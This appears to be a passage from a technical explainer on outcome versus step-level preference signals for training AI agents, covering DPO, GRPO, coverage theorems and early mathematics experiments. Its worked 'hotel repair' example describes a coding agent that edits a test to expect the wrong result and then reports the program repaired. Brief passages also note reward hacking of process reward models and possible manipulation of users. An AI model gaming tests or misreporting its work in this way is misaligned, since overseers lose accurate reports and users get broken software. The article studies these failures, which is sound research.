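# Judging the answer or judging the steps: outcome and step-level preference signals for training long-horizon AI agents

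## What it means to judge the answer or judge a step

Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to behave more often in the ways that scored well. When the task is to answer a short question, there is little choice about what to score. An agent that repairs software or researches a topic may take dozens of steps before it delivers a result, and its trainers can score the result, the steps, or both.

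The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing the next step from everything that has happened so far. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including all reasoning, actions and observations, up to the final result. A step is one unit of a trajectory that a judge can assess on its own, either a line of reasoning or one turn in which the agent acts and sees what happens. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps in a trajectory. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that the horizon for agents commonly runs from 10 to more than 100 turns. Such a trajectory often exceeds 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), compared with roughly 500 to 30,000 for one piece of mathematical reasoning.

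An outcome signal is a score or preference that depends only on the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. A step signal is a score or preference for a single step. Either can come from a reward model, a second model that developers train on human or automatic judgements to predict scores for new work. An outcome reward model learns from labels of final results, and a process reward model learns from labels of steps.

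Step signals are attractive because they help with credit assignment, which means working out which steps caused a success or a failure. Zhang gives the example of a failed run in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and finds that a single pass-or-fail verdict becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating step-level signals. These signals can measure different things, because a "good step" can have at least three meanings.

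### From comparisons to scores

Many judgements used in training are comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. They found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than they could score them individually. Each comparison is recorded as a preference pair, which contains two trajectories, two parts of trajectories, or two candidate next steps, and a label showing which one the judge preferred.

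To get from comparisons to scores, Christiano and colleagues assumed that each trajectory τ has a hidden score R(τ), the sum of the rewards for its steps, and that a higher score makes a preference more likely:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂))

The sign ≻ means "preferred to". The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. With equal scores, the judge picks each trajectory half the time; a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. To train the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula is a convenient approximation to how people choose, as described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and Christiano and colleagues also had to assume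 that people answer at random 10% of the time.

The same formula serves for two candidate next steps, a and a′, from a shared starting point s:

P(a ≻ a′ | s) = exp r(s, a) / (exp r(s, a) + exp r(s, a′))

The algebra is nearly the same, but the judge's choice now provides different information. Two complete software repairs may differ in forty places, and a single preference between them doesn't show which difference mattered. If the judge compares two possible next steps from the same s, only that step differs, so the preference applies to it directly.

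### DPO and GRPO in outline

The original recipe has two stages: fit a reward model to the preferences, then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual objective, which is to maximise reward without straying far from a reference model π₀. For any reward function there is an exact expression for the policy π that does this best. Turned round, the expression gives the reward of an answer y as β log (π(y) / π₀(y)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only gaps count. What remains is a loss for each pair of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

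loss = −log σ( β log (π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − β log (π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap into a probability, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it is larger when the policy ranks the two in the wrong order.

If the rejected response y⁻ is a whole solution, the update lowers the probability of all of it, including any correct opening steps. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes this problem and the remedy from an earlier method, Step-DPO, which holds the correct opening steps fixed and compares only a correct next step with an incorrect one.

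Researchers have also applied the idea to agents. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) starts from failed trajectories. A stronger model proposes alternative actions at each step, a process reward model selects the promising ones, and the policy then continues from each of these to the end of the task (a rollout). An alternative enters the training data only if its rollout succeeds. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) instead pairs an expert's action, which is preferred, with a different action that the student model proposes in the same state, which is rejected. Both methods store a state, a better action and a worse action, but "better" means that the action led to success in the first method and that an expert chose it in the second.

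GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no pairs. The policy attempts the same task several times (64 times in that work), each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, and the method compares each reward with the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. In the outcome version, every token of an attempt gets the same Aᵢ, whatever it contributed. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that if all the attempts in a group score the same, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version, in which a process reward model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on, so a step still gets credit for what follows it as well as for itself.

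### A six-step repair

Suppose a hotel's booking program counts the nights between two dates. One test covers a stay from 28 February to 1 March 2024. The program returns one night, but the right count is two because 2024 was a leap year. A coding agent has to repair the program, and its trainers record a success if all tests pass at the end. The table follows one attempt, with invented probabilities. Before the agent acts, its policy has a 0.50 chance of success.

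| Step | What the agent does | Valid? | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage | Reviewer approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the failing test and restates the failure | Yes | 0.50 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 2 | Attributes the fault to rounding and rewrites that code; two more tests fail | No | 0.30 | −0.20 | Yes |
| 3 | Restores the old code | Yes | 0.55 | +0.25 | Yes |
| 4 | Finds that the program gives February 28 days in every year | Yes | 0.70 | +0.15 | Yes |
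| 5 | Edits the test so that it expects one night | Yes | 0.98 | +0.28 | No |
| 6 | Runs the tests, which all pass, and reports the program repaired | No | 1.00 | +0.02 | No |

The outcome label is 1, a success. The program still loses a night every leap year.

Validity, in the narrow sense of the table, means that a step contains no false statement and does what the agent says it does. Progress means that the step raises the chance of success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure it by the advantage:

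A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of success if the policy continues from s as usual, and Q(s, a) is the chance if it first takes step a. Because the tests in this example behave identically on every run, each step's advantage is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. The advantage is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 for step 2 and 0.55 − 0.30 = +0.25 for step 3.

Approval means that a competent reviewer who sees only the trajectory up to that point would want the agent to take the step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses approval in roughly this sense. Its overseer estimates how much an action improves future prospects, and the estimate must not depend on the action's actual consequences.

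The three labels agree only on steps 3 and 4. Step 1 is sound and a reviewer would accept it, but it gains nothing because the task description already contained the failure. At step 2 the diagnosis is false and the chance of success drops, but a reviewer who knew only what the agent knew would probably let it try, since rounding is a common reason for a count to come out one short. The edit at step 5 is correct code and the agent describes it accurately, so it would pass a narrow check of validity. It also has the largest advantage of the six steps, but a reviewer would reject it.

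If GRPO uses the outcome label as the reward and two of the four attempts in a group pass, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so this passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. Training then reinforces the wrong turn, its reversal and the edited test equally. Another attempt that found the leap-year fault but ran out of turns before fixing it gets −1 at every step.

This repair is a shortcut solution, meaning a trajectory that earns the outcome signal by a route that the task-setter would reject or that does not generalise. Reward hacking occurs when a policy uses such shortcuts to raise its measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. A trace error, by contrast, is a mistake in the reasoning of a solution whose final answer is correct.

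Progress labels of this kind cannot catch the shortcut, because they spread the outcome label over the steps and so use the same definition of success. The six advantages sum to 0.50, which is the final result (1) minus the starting chance of success (0.50), because each step's "after" is the next step's "before" and everything in between cancels. If the trainers instead count a success only when the program passes tests that the agent cannot edit, the outcome label becomes 0. Step 5 might then lower the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.05, since an agent that sees its tests pass will stop work, and the step's advantage would be −0.55.

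Progress also depends on which policy completes the task after a step. A very strong policy could repair the program from almost any of these states, so its chance of success would barely change and every step's advantage would be near zero. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate "prover" policy, chosen because its chance of success varies across the steps that the policy in training tends to take.

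### What labellers have been asked to mark

Working definitions of a good step tend to blend the three meanings. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the steps of mathematics solutions. A neutral step had to be appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also had to advance the solution, and any other step was negative. "Correct" concerns validity, "advance" concerns progress, and "appropriate" and "reasonable" seem close to approval. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The label therefore marks the first failure of either validity or progress.

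*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for scoring each step taken by an agent that uses tools. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly helps, which includes spotting and correcting an earlier error. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but exploratory or redundant, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error.

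These rules would treat the hotel repair very differently. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, step 2 is a major mistake, so every later step counts as incorrect, including the reversal and the true diagnosis. In the phase that supplied most of Lightman and colleagues' labels, labelling stopped at the first negative step, so nobody would reach the edited test. Fan and colleagues' rule would most naturally give −1 to step 2, +1 to steps 3 and 4, and −1 to steps 5 and 6. The two older rules were for mathematics, where one logical error can invalidate everything after it, and they fit less well when an agent can make a mistake and then fix it.

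Fan and colleagues' labels also give some idea of how often outcome and step labels disagree in practice. Their annotators marked 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories from four sets of tasks. Depending on the set, between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful trajectories were incorrect, and between 26% and 64% of the steps in failed ones were correct. An outcome label thus misdescribes many steps, and on these figures it misdescribes a larger share of the steps in failed trajectories than in successful ones.

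### Reasoning and actions

A step can be an action or a line in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A judge can observe different things about each. In a mathematics problem, the text so far is nearly the whole situation, so a researcher can copy the first ten lines, have the model continue from there a hundred times and count the successes. An agent's situation also includes files, web pages and other people's replies. Zhang treats it as only partly observed, so the written log may omit something that decided the outcome, and a faithful rerun has to restore the environment as well as the text. Some actions also can't be undone, such as the mistaken emails and deletions of essential files that Fan and colleagues mention.

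Actions do have one advantage for the judge because they leave evidence. Step 5 changed a line in the test file, and the judge can see that change whatever the agent wrote about it. With a line of reasoning, the judge can check whether it is true but can't tell from the text alone whether the model relied on it. Written reasoning is faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer. When it is unfaithful, a label on a reasoning step rates only the text, not how the model reached its answer.

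The size of a step also matters. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the policy receives a reward or a response from the environment, so an hour of uninterrupted reasoning would count as a single step. A process reward model for mathematics typically scores each line as a separate step.

### Preferences that look at the path, and mixed signals

A preference between two whole trajectories may not be an outcome signal, because the preference pair records which one the judge chose but not why. Suppose a judge compares the hotel repair with an attempt that corrects the calendar but leaves an unrelated test failing. A judge who looks at the test report will prefer the hotel repair, while one who reads the code changes will prefer the other attempt.

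Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of how people choose between trajectories. People may prefer the one that collects more reward, as Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes, or the one with less regret. Regret measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available, summed over the trajectory. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, for example, is a poor decision with an excellent result. When Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people in a simple driving task on a grid, regret predicted those preferences better than reward did. The two accounts predict the same preferences when nothing in the environment is random and both trajectories start from the same place and run to the end, because of the same cancellation that made the six advantages add up.

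Whoever collects the preferences can influence which account people follow. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) brought people's choices close to either account by showing them the relevant figures or by training them. Rewording the question also worked, but only for some accounts in some settings. So a developer who collects trajectory preferences without deciding what the judges should look at may get an unknown mixture of judgments about results and conduct.

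Deliberate mixtures are also common. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) builds trajectory pairs from outcome rewards and step pairs from shared histories, and trains an agent on both. *Step-KTO* (2025) combines the correctness of steps with that of final answers in mathematics. Setlur and colleagues add a weighted step advantage to the outcome reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that hybrids are hard to calibrate and that their signals may conflict. It also warns that a process reward model which favours plausible-looking steps may teach a policy to sound correct while becoming less reliable. In the hotel repair, the outcome signal favours step 5 but the reviewer is against it, so what the agent learns depends on how the two are weighted.

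### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A mathematical proof can establish how much a policy can learn in principle from one label per attempt. The proof depends on stated assumptions, often including that the labels measure the right thing, which is what fails at step 5. Training experiments show which signal produced the better policy on particular tasks with a particular budget. The earliest thorough comparison, in 2022, used school mathematics. But if experimenters grade only final answers, a policy that has learned shortcuts looks like one that has improved, so it matters whether anyone read the trajectories. Experiments on agents add tools and consequences, but their results may depend heavily on the environment.

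Tests of shortcuts plant a loophole, such as a test file that the agent can edit, and check whether training leads the policy to use it. They can prove that a signal can teach a shortcut, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. Experiments on faithfulness change or remove written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. The results are evidence about whether a label on a reasoning step applies to the computation that produced the answer. Comparisons of judges with experts show how good step labels can be at best, and cost records show how many a developer can afford.

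Research on human problem solving provides evidence by analogy. Examiners and teachers have long given credit for method as well as answers, and they have met versions of most of these problems. But a policy trained with GRPO receives only a numerical reward, without the explanation a pupil can ask for when a step loses marks.

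## What the mathematics proves about one label per attempt

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of long tasks, an agent can learn from one label per attempt without needing labels for a large share of the possible trajectories. The paper describes the opposite view as the conventional wisdom. An agent that picks one of two actions at each of 20 steps can produce 2²⁰ different trajectories, or about a million. On the conventional view, a learner with one label per attempt would need labels for a large share of them, while step labels would let it settle 20 small choices separately. Later papers found other tasks for which this view is right. Which case applies depends on what the recorded attempts cover and on how the outcome depends on the steps.

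### Two kinds of coverage

Suppose a developer has a fixed collection of attempts by an old policy μ and wants to use them to find a better policy π. Theorists call this offline reinforcement learning. They describe the task as a series of states, where a state holds everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. The collection helps only if the old policy sometimes did what the new one would do. Coverage measures how far that is so, and there are two versions:

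C_traj = the largest value of P_π(τ) / P_μ(τ) over all trajectories τ

C_sa = the largest value of P_π(s, a) / P_μ(s, a) over all states s and actions a, at any step

High values mean poor coverage. Take the 20-step task and suppose that the state is just the step number. At every step, the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the new policy always takes the same one. The new policy takes that action with probability 1 and the old policy takes it with probability ½, so C_sa is 2. But the old policy produces the new policy's complete trajectory with probability 1/2²⁰, so C_traj is 2²⁰, or about a million.

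C_sa can never exceed C_traj, because many trajectories pass through the same state and action and all of them count towards its coverage. Step labels require only the coverage that C_sa measures, since the learner can estimate the reward for a step from every attempt that contains it. Researchers had generally believed that outcome labels require the coverage that C_traj measures.

### When the outcome is a sum

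In Jia and colleagues' setting, every step has a true reward, and the outcome label R is the sum of these rewards over the trajectory. Their method converts outcome labels into step labels. It uses half of the recorded attempts to fit a reward function r, minimising the sum of (r(τ) − R)², where r(τ) is the total of r over trajectory τ. It then uses r to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and any algorithm designed for step labels can train on that half.

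Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function is one of N candidates. With n labelled attempts, the error in the estimated value of a policy is then at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C_sa × log N / n)

The number of attempts the learner needs to get the error down to ε therefore grows as H³ × C_sa / ε², which is polynomial in the horizon. At 20 steps, H³ is 8,000 and 2^H is about a million. At 100 steps, H³ is a million and 2^H is about 10³⁰.

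It is surprising that C_sa is enough, because a reward function can fit the totals while misjudging individual steps, for example by overrating step 3 and underrating step 8 by the same amount. A new policy that takes step 3 but not step 8 would then look better than it is. Jia and colleagues limit this error with what they call the change of trajectory measure lemma. For any function f of states and actions, with f(τ) its total over a trajectory τ, the average of f(τ)² under the new policy is at most about H³ × C_sa times its average under the old one. They apply the lemma to the error f = r* − r, where r* is the true reward and r is the fitted one.

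The argument starts from a state s that the old policy visits often. What happens after s does not depend on the route the agent took to reach it. If the error built up before s varied from attempt to attempt, the error after s could not reliably cancel the variation, and the totals would fit badly. The totals fit well, so the error built up before s must have nearly the same value, p(s), by every common route. The error after s must then be about −p(s), so a step from s to s′ has an error of about p(s′) − p(s). These differences cancel along a whole trajectory, as the intermediate terms did when the six advantages of the hotel repair were added up. The new policy may also visit states that the old one rarely visited, but at any given step it visits them at most C_sa times as often as the old one did.

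The fitted rewards can therefore be wrong about individual steps and still rank policies correctly. If r assigns some of one step's credit to the next, every policy's total stays the same. The theorem supports training on outcomes, but it doesn't mean that a developer can use the fitted rewards to identify which step went wrong.

The simplest form of the result requires the old attempts to cover every policy the learner might end up with. Jia and colleagues also give a version that assumes the worst about whatever the attempts leave uncertain, and it requires them to cover only the best policy.

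### Preference pairs, and the trouble with text

The result extends to preferences between whole trajectories under the Bradley-Terry model, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of total rewards. This factor arises because a trajectory that scores 10 higher than another already wins 99.995% of the time under the model, so the judge's choices hardly differ between a gap of 10 and a gap of 12. Jia and colleagues prove a similar bound for DPO in environments where each action has a predictable effect. Most earlier analyses of DPO relied on C_traj, so the improvement is potentially exponential for some tasks, such as those in robotics.

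Jia and colleagues acknowledge that most of that improvement disappears for language models. When DPO treats each token as an action, the state is all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole trajectory and C_sa is essentially the same as C_traj. This also affects an agent whose state has to include its full history, because two attempts that differ at step 1 never reach the same state again. The theorem still holds for such an agent, but its bound on the number of attempts may be astronomical.

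DPO's penalty for diverging from the reference model limits the problem. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty makes no trajectory more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does, however long the task. This limit is about 22,000 when β = 0.1 and about 485 million when β = 0.05, so the protection depends on keeping the new policy fairly close to the reference model.

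### When the agent gathers its own attempts

GRPO and similar methods collect new attempts as the policy changes. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) analysed this online case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They use coverability, C_cov, to describe how well the best possible collection of attempts could cover all the policies under consideration. Their algorithm gets within ε of the best policy after roughly C_cov × d × H³ / ε² attempts, where d measures how complicated the candidate reward and value functions are. A comparable algorithm with step labels needs about 1/H as many attempts.

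The way the algorithm collects attempts provides some credit assignment. For each h from 1 to H, it follows the new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. It also has to estimate the rewards and the expected future returns together. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that fits a reward model first and then explores with it can get stuck collecting uninformative attempts, and in the worst case never recovers.

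They also prove that learning from outcome labels can take exponentially more attempts than learning from step labels, even when a task has only two steps and the learner knows exactly what each action leads to. In their example, the reward depends on d unknown numbers through a fairly simple formula (a generalised linear function). With step labels, about d²/ε² attempts are enough to get within ε of the best policy. With outcome labels, any algorithm that reliably gets within 0.1 of the best policy needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d. Adding the two steps' rewards together makes the task as hard as the ReLU bandit, a known problem in which nearly every choice gives the same reward and only choices close to a hidden direction give more.

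This gap grows with the complexity of the reward, so it can be large even when the horizon is short. It is consistent with the positive result because C_cov must be enormous in these tasks. A learner with step labels can work out the simple formula behind the rewards, so it doesn't have to try actions in every direction.

### The exact price for summed rewards

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how many attempts are needed to learn from outcome labels when the goal is a sum of step rewards. They let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, so totals run up to H, and their rates are not directly comparable with those above. Their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴ × C_sa / ε² attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general, even with good coverage.

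Their hardest case shows where the fourth power comes from. At each step the learner chooses between two actions, one of which has a reward higher by a small amount Δ. The label is H with probability R/H, where R is the true total reward, and 0 otherwise. One better choice therefore raises the chance of a positive label by only Δ/H. Because that chance is close to one half, the learner needs about (H/Δ)² attempts to detect the difference. If it chooses wrongly at a sizable fraction of the steps, it loses about HΔ in total reward, so an error of ε corresponds to Δ = ε/H. Substituting this gives (H²/ε)², or H⁴/ε².

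Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² attempts for step labels, and outcome labels require H times as many. Because the step-label figure is a minimum, the factor of H is exact only where a step-level algorithm reaches it. Developers often care about error as a percentage of the maximum return. In that case ε grows in proportion to H, so the number of attempts grows as H² with outcome labels and as H with step labels. Going from 20 steps to 100 then requires 25 times as many attempts with outcome labels and 5 times as many with step labels.

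Ren and Xie extend their upper bound to preference pairs and report that the leading dependence on the horizon stays the same. However, the constants in that bound grow exponentially with the horizon unless the judge's choices become less sensitive to differences in return as tasks get longer.

### When every step has to succeed

The intuition about a million trajectories is right for tasks in which every step must be correct. Ren and Xie prove that such a task can require on the order of 2^H attempts, where H is the number of steps. In their example, each step offers one right action and one wrong one, and the label is 1 only if the agent chooses correctly every time.

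With 20 steps and two possible actions at each, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts, and each failure rules out only one combination. With step labels, one attempt is enough to find the solution, because a "wrong" label on one action shows that the other was right. One label per attempt can also work if it contains more information. If the label gave the number of right choices, each attempt would supply one linear equation, and about 20 random attempts would normally be enough to identify all 20 right choices.

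| What the label shows | Attempts needed for 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Whether each choice was right | 1 |
| How many choices were right | About 20 |
| Whether all the choices were right | About a million, on average, with random play |

Better algorithms don't help much with the last kind of label. Ren and Xie show that for any learner given n random attempts at an H-step task, there is some version of the task where its success rate falls short of the best possible by at least ¼ × (1 − n/2^(H−1)). After 100,000 attempts at the 20-step task, that shortfall is still at least 0.20.

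C_sa is only 2 in this example, so poor coverage of single steps is not the cause. The theorem about sums doesn't apply because the outcome is a product of the step results. The outcome could be turned into a sum by recording in the state whether the agent has made a mistake so far and giving a single reward at the end. But random play almost never reaches the last step without a mistake, so C_sa would rise from 2 to about a million. Text poses the same difficulty because its state also has to contain the history.

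Many outcomes lie between a plain sum and a strict product. For these, Ren and Xie define a coefficient that compares the step-by-step difference between two candidate reward functions with the difference between their predicted outcomes. In the all-success task, two candidates can disagree about every step and still both predict failure for nearly every attempt, so the coefficient is huge. If this coefficient and a second one for information lost in planning both stay small, a polynomial number of attempts is enough under some further conditions.

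A trained agent also starts out much better than random play. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, it completes a 20-step task in 36% of attempts and has plenty of successes to learn from. At 80% per step, it completes the same task about once in 87 attempts, and nearly half of all GRPO groups of 64 would contain no success and give it nothing to learn from. At 95% per step and 100 steps, it succeeds about once in 170 attempts. An agent can also sometimes recover from a mistake, as the hotel agent did when it reversed its wrong turn at step 3. The barrier therefore matters most for long tasks with steps that the agent can't yet do reliably and where mistakes are hard to undo.

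### Which number to use as a step reward

Developers who have only outcome labels often make step labels from them by running rollouts, which takes computing time. Each step label can be the expected return Q(s, a) or the advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage is a sound reward and that Q can be a misleading one.

Their proof uses a standard identity. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π and A^μ for the advantages measured with any other policy μ. Then

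J(π) = J(μ) + the expected sum of A^μ(s, a) over the steps that π takes

Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy with the largest expected sum of advantages also has the largest expected return, even if μ is a poor policy.

No such identity holds for Q. Jia and colleagues give a two-step counterexample, which the following table presents as a coding agent's choices. The agent first rewrites or patches a module, then tests the result or skips testing. The Q-values come from a policy μ that always rewrites and skips testing, which earns 0.

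| Path | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, test | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Rewrite, skip | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Patch, test | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Patch, skip | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values chooses to patch and test, and gets a return of 2/3 when it could have got 1. The Q-value of patching already includes the return of 1/2 from following μ afterwards, and the Q-value of the second step counts that part again. Advantages avoid this double counting, and here their sums equal the true returns because J(μ) is 0.

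The learner does have to add up the advantages over the whole task. If it takes the action with the largest advantage at each step, it will also choose to patch, since 1/2 is more than 0. The theorem doesn't show how quickly a policy will learn from a given set of advantages. The counterexample proves that rewarding Q-values can fail but doesn't show how often it does.

### The step reward inside GRPO

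GRPO seems to treat all the steps of an attempt alike, but Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that it contains an implicit step reward. It appears whenever several attempts in a group begin with exactly the same tokens. Each attempt pushes the probability of that shared opening up or down according to its own advantage. If k attempts share the opening and their mean outcome is m, the pushes add up to

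k × (m − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training affects the opening as if a process reward model had scored it m, the expected result from that point as estimated from rollouts. The equivalence is exact for a common version of GRPO that weights all tokens equally and makes one update per batch.

Sullivan and Koller then checked how often attempts overlap. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six attempts had some implicit step structure. That figure overstates the amount of step-level information, because a group can count even if only two of its attempts overlap and they share only their first token. The shared portion grew considerably during training. Once an attempt diverges from all the others, every later token gets the plain outcome score. Two attempts that do the same thing in different words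 share nothing from the point where the wording differs.

The factor k can cause problems. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, six attempts score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 1, and the last three share an opening. The mean for that opening is 0.33, below the group mean of 0.42, so it gets an advantage of about −0.22, counted three times. Training therefore makes the opening of the best attempt less likely. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides by k, so the opening still gets a negative advantage but it counts only once. In tests with two small models, λ-GRPO did better than GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, although the margins of error on some benchmarks were wide. It also reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many training steps, on average, without any step labels.

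### What the theorems assume about the labels

The theory papers compare outcome labels with ideal step labels. Jia and colleagues define a step label as the true reward for the step. Chen and colleagues, like Ren and Xie, allow random errors in outcome labels but require the labels to be right on average. Real step labels come from people or reward models, whose errors may be systematic.

Random errors in step labels only increase the number of attempts needed, because the learner can average them out, but a systematic error can stop it from ever succeeding. Suppose a judge in the 20-step task is right about 19 steps and always wrong about the other one. A learner that trusts the judge will make the same mistake every time, however many labels it collects. If it also had an outcome check, it would discover the problem on the first attempt and could then find the bad step in at most 20 more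 by changing one choice at a time. With outcome labels alone, it would need about a million attempts.

The theorems also leave out reward hacking. In the theory, a policy that earns more reward is better by definition, but a policy in training can find steps that a reward model overrates. Sullivan and Koller describe learned process reward models as particularly susceptible to this, and give this as one reason developers have made limited use of them in reinforcement learning.

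Outcome checks have the same weakness if they accept wrong work. In the 20-step task, a check that passes one failed attempt in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false successes for every real one under random play. Errors that a policy can exploit are more serious. In the hotel repair, extra data would only push the learner further toward editing the test. Good coverage makes this worse, because a learner is more likely to pick up the shortcut if the recorded attempts include it.

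## Training experiments on mathematics problems

The theorems assume labels that are right on average, but experiments can show what happens with the labels developers actually obtain. Many of these experiments use mathematics because a program can check a final answer instantly and people can read the working to see whether it makes sense.

### Grade-school problems, 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model with 70 billion parameters in two ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome-only training, the model saw five worked examples and then attempted each training problem 96 times. The researchers trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer and repeated the cycle up to five times. For comparison, they trained the same model to imitate complete solutions written by people.

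At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave its most common answer. The outcome-only model was wrong on 23.5% of problems and the imitation model on 22.3%. Outcome-only training needed far less human-written text, because each problem's label was one to four tokens long, while a written solution took hundreds.

The models differed more in their working than in their final answers. Human raters checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model for mistakes. The trace error rate, the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step, was 19.8% for the outcome-only model and 11.4% for the imitation model. One example, chosen to show faulty reasoning, asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-only model correctly worked out six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days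 in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the right answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues also used outcome and process reward models to choose among the 96 solutions, and in some runs they trained the policy against these reward models. People supplied the step labels.

| How the policy learned | How it chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
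| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Five examples, then training against the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then training against the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
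| Human solutions, then training against the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The trace error rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. For the outcome-only model with majority voting, the rate is 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. Small differences in the last column therefore mean little.

The table shows only a modest benefit from step labels, though the results are often cited in their favour. When the policy had learned from human solutions, switching from the outcome reward model to the process reward model reduced trace error only from 4.4% to 3.5%. In the last two rows, the outcome reward model did slightly better. The large improvements came from imitating human solutions and from using a learned reward model of either kind. Imitation also differs from outcome-only training in more than the signal, because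 the imitating model sees complete good solutions and doesn't have to find its own.

Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers also improved the working. Uesato and colleagues had this model predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed 85% of the time with human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct, but only 77% of the time with the correctness of the final answer, which was the kind of label it was trained on. The researchers' explanation is that a model can detect a bad step more easily than it can compute the answer, so it learned to check steps.

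They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so training on answers also discourages many bad steps. An assistant trained on reported user satisfaction might score higher by manipulating its users, and the outcome signal would then encourage manipulation.

Better reasoning steps also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the imitation model could skip the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident, its error rate with the process reward model fell about fivefold, to 2.7%, while the outcome-only model's error rate fell about threefold.

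### Choosing among solutions, 2023

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used models built on GPT-4 and a harder set of competition-style problems, MATH. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, a reward model picked one, and a program checked its final answer. The experiment therefore tests how well each kind of reward model selects from existing solutions. It does not show what a solver would learn from either signal, because the researchers did not train the solver with them.

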